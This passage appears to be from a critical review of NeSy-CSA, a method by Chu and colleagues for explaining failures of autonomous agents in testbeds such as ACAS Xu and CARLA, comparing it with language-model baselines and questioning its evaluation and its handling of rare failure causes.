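The third step reduced the number of factors from about 11 to about three. To test a conclusion, the tool changes only the scenario parameters it lists as causes of the failure, each by at most 30% of its range, and runs the agent again. The table shows how often the agent then passed, for 200 failures on each testbed. The baselines are the same kind of explanation from a language model alone, with calculation tools, and with instructions to reason step by step.

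| Testbed | Language model alone | With tools | Step by step | NeSy-CSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 71.3% | 62.7% | 59.8% | 99.5% |
| Coop Navi | 59.3% | 51.8% | 44.0% | 69.3% |
| BipedalWalker | 79.5% | 80.2% | 70.7% | 87.0% |
| CARLA | 47.5% | 50.0% | 53.8% | 61.0% |

On average, NeSy-CSA scores 18 percentage points above the three baselines and 13 points above the best baseline on each testbed. Removing the program code lowers its average from 79.2% to 64.6%, so the checked calculations contribute to its performance.

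The 99.5% is less impressive than it looks because failures are rare. Only 201 of the 6,000 ACAS Xu scenarios in the study were failures, so a random scenario from that set would pass about 97% of the time. Changing parameters by up to 30% of their range can move the aircraft out of a small failure region even if the explanation is wrong. Changing the same number of randomly chosen parameters by the same amount would be a useful control, but Chu and colleagues did not do this.

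One of their examples shows how an unchecked explanation can go wrong. In a Coop Navi run, agent 2 stopped 0.22 units from its landmark, just outside the limit of 0.2. The language model alone attributed the failure to a collision that had not happened. With step-by-step reasoning, it attributed the failure to agent 1, which had in fact reached its landmark. A tester who grouped failures by either explanation would have put this one in the wrong group. NeSy-CSA identified the correct agent and distance, but exceeding the distance limit is what defines the failure, so its answer doesn't explain why agent 2 stopped short.

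Chu and colleagues explain failures one at a time. They don't group the failures or compare their explanations with clusters of trajectories, so there is no evidence yet that their method separates kinds of failure better than distance does. Like other ways of comparing failures by cause, it should at least be unaffected by irrelevant vehicles.

It has its own problem with rare failures, because the third step looks at the average difference between all failed runs and all successful ones. Suppose 5% of failures come from unusually fast intruders, three standard deviations above normal, and speed makes no difference to the other 95%. The average speed in failed runs is only about 0.15 standard deviations higher, well below the cutoff of 0.5, so the tool discards speed. Opposite causes can also cancel out, for instance if half the collisions involve intruders from the left and half from the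 right. With only two or three factors left for each testbed, there would be few groups, and the rarest kinds of failure would be the most likely to be grouped with common ones.

A direct comparison would group the same failures once by cause and once by trajectory, then test whether a parameter change that prevents one failure also prevents the others in its group. If grouping by cause is better, the change should prevent more of the failures in those groups.
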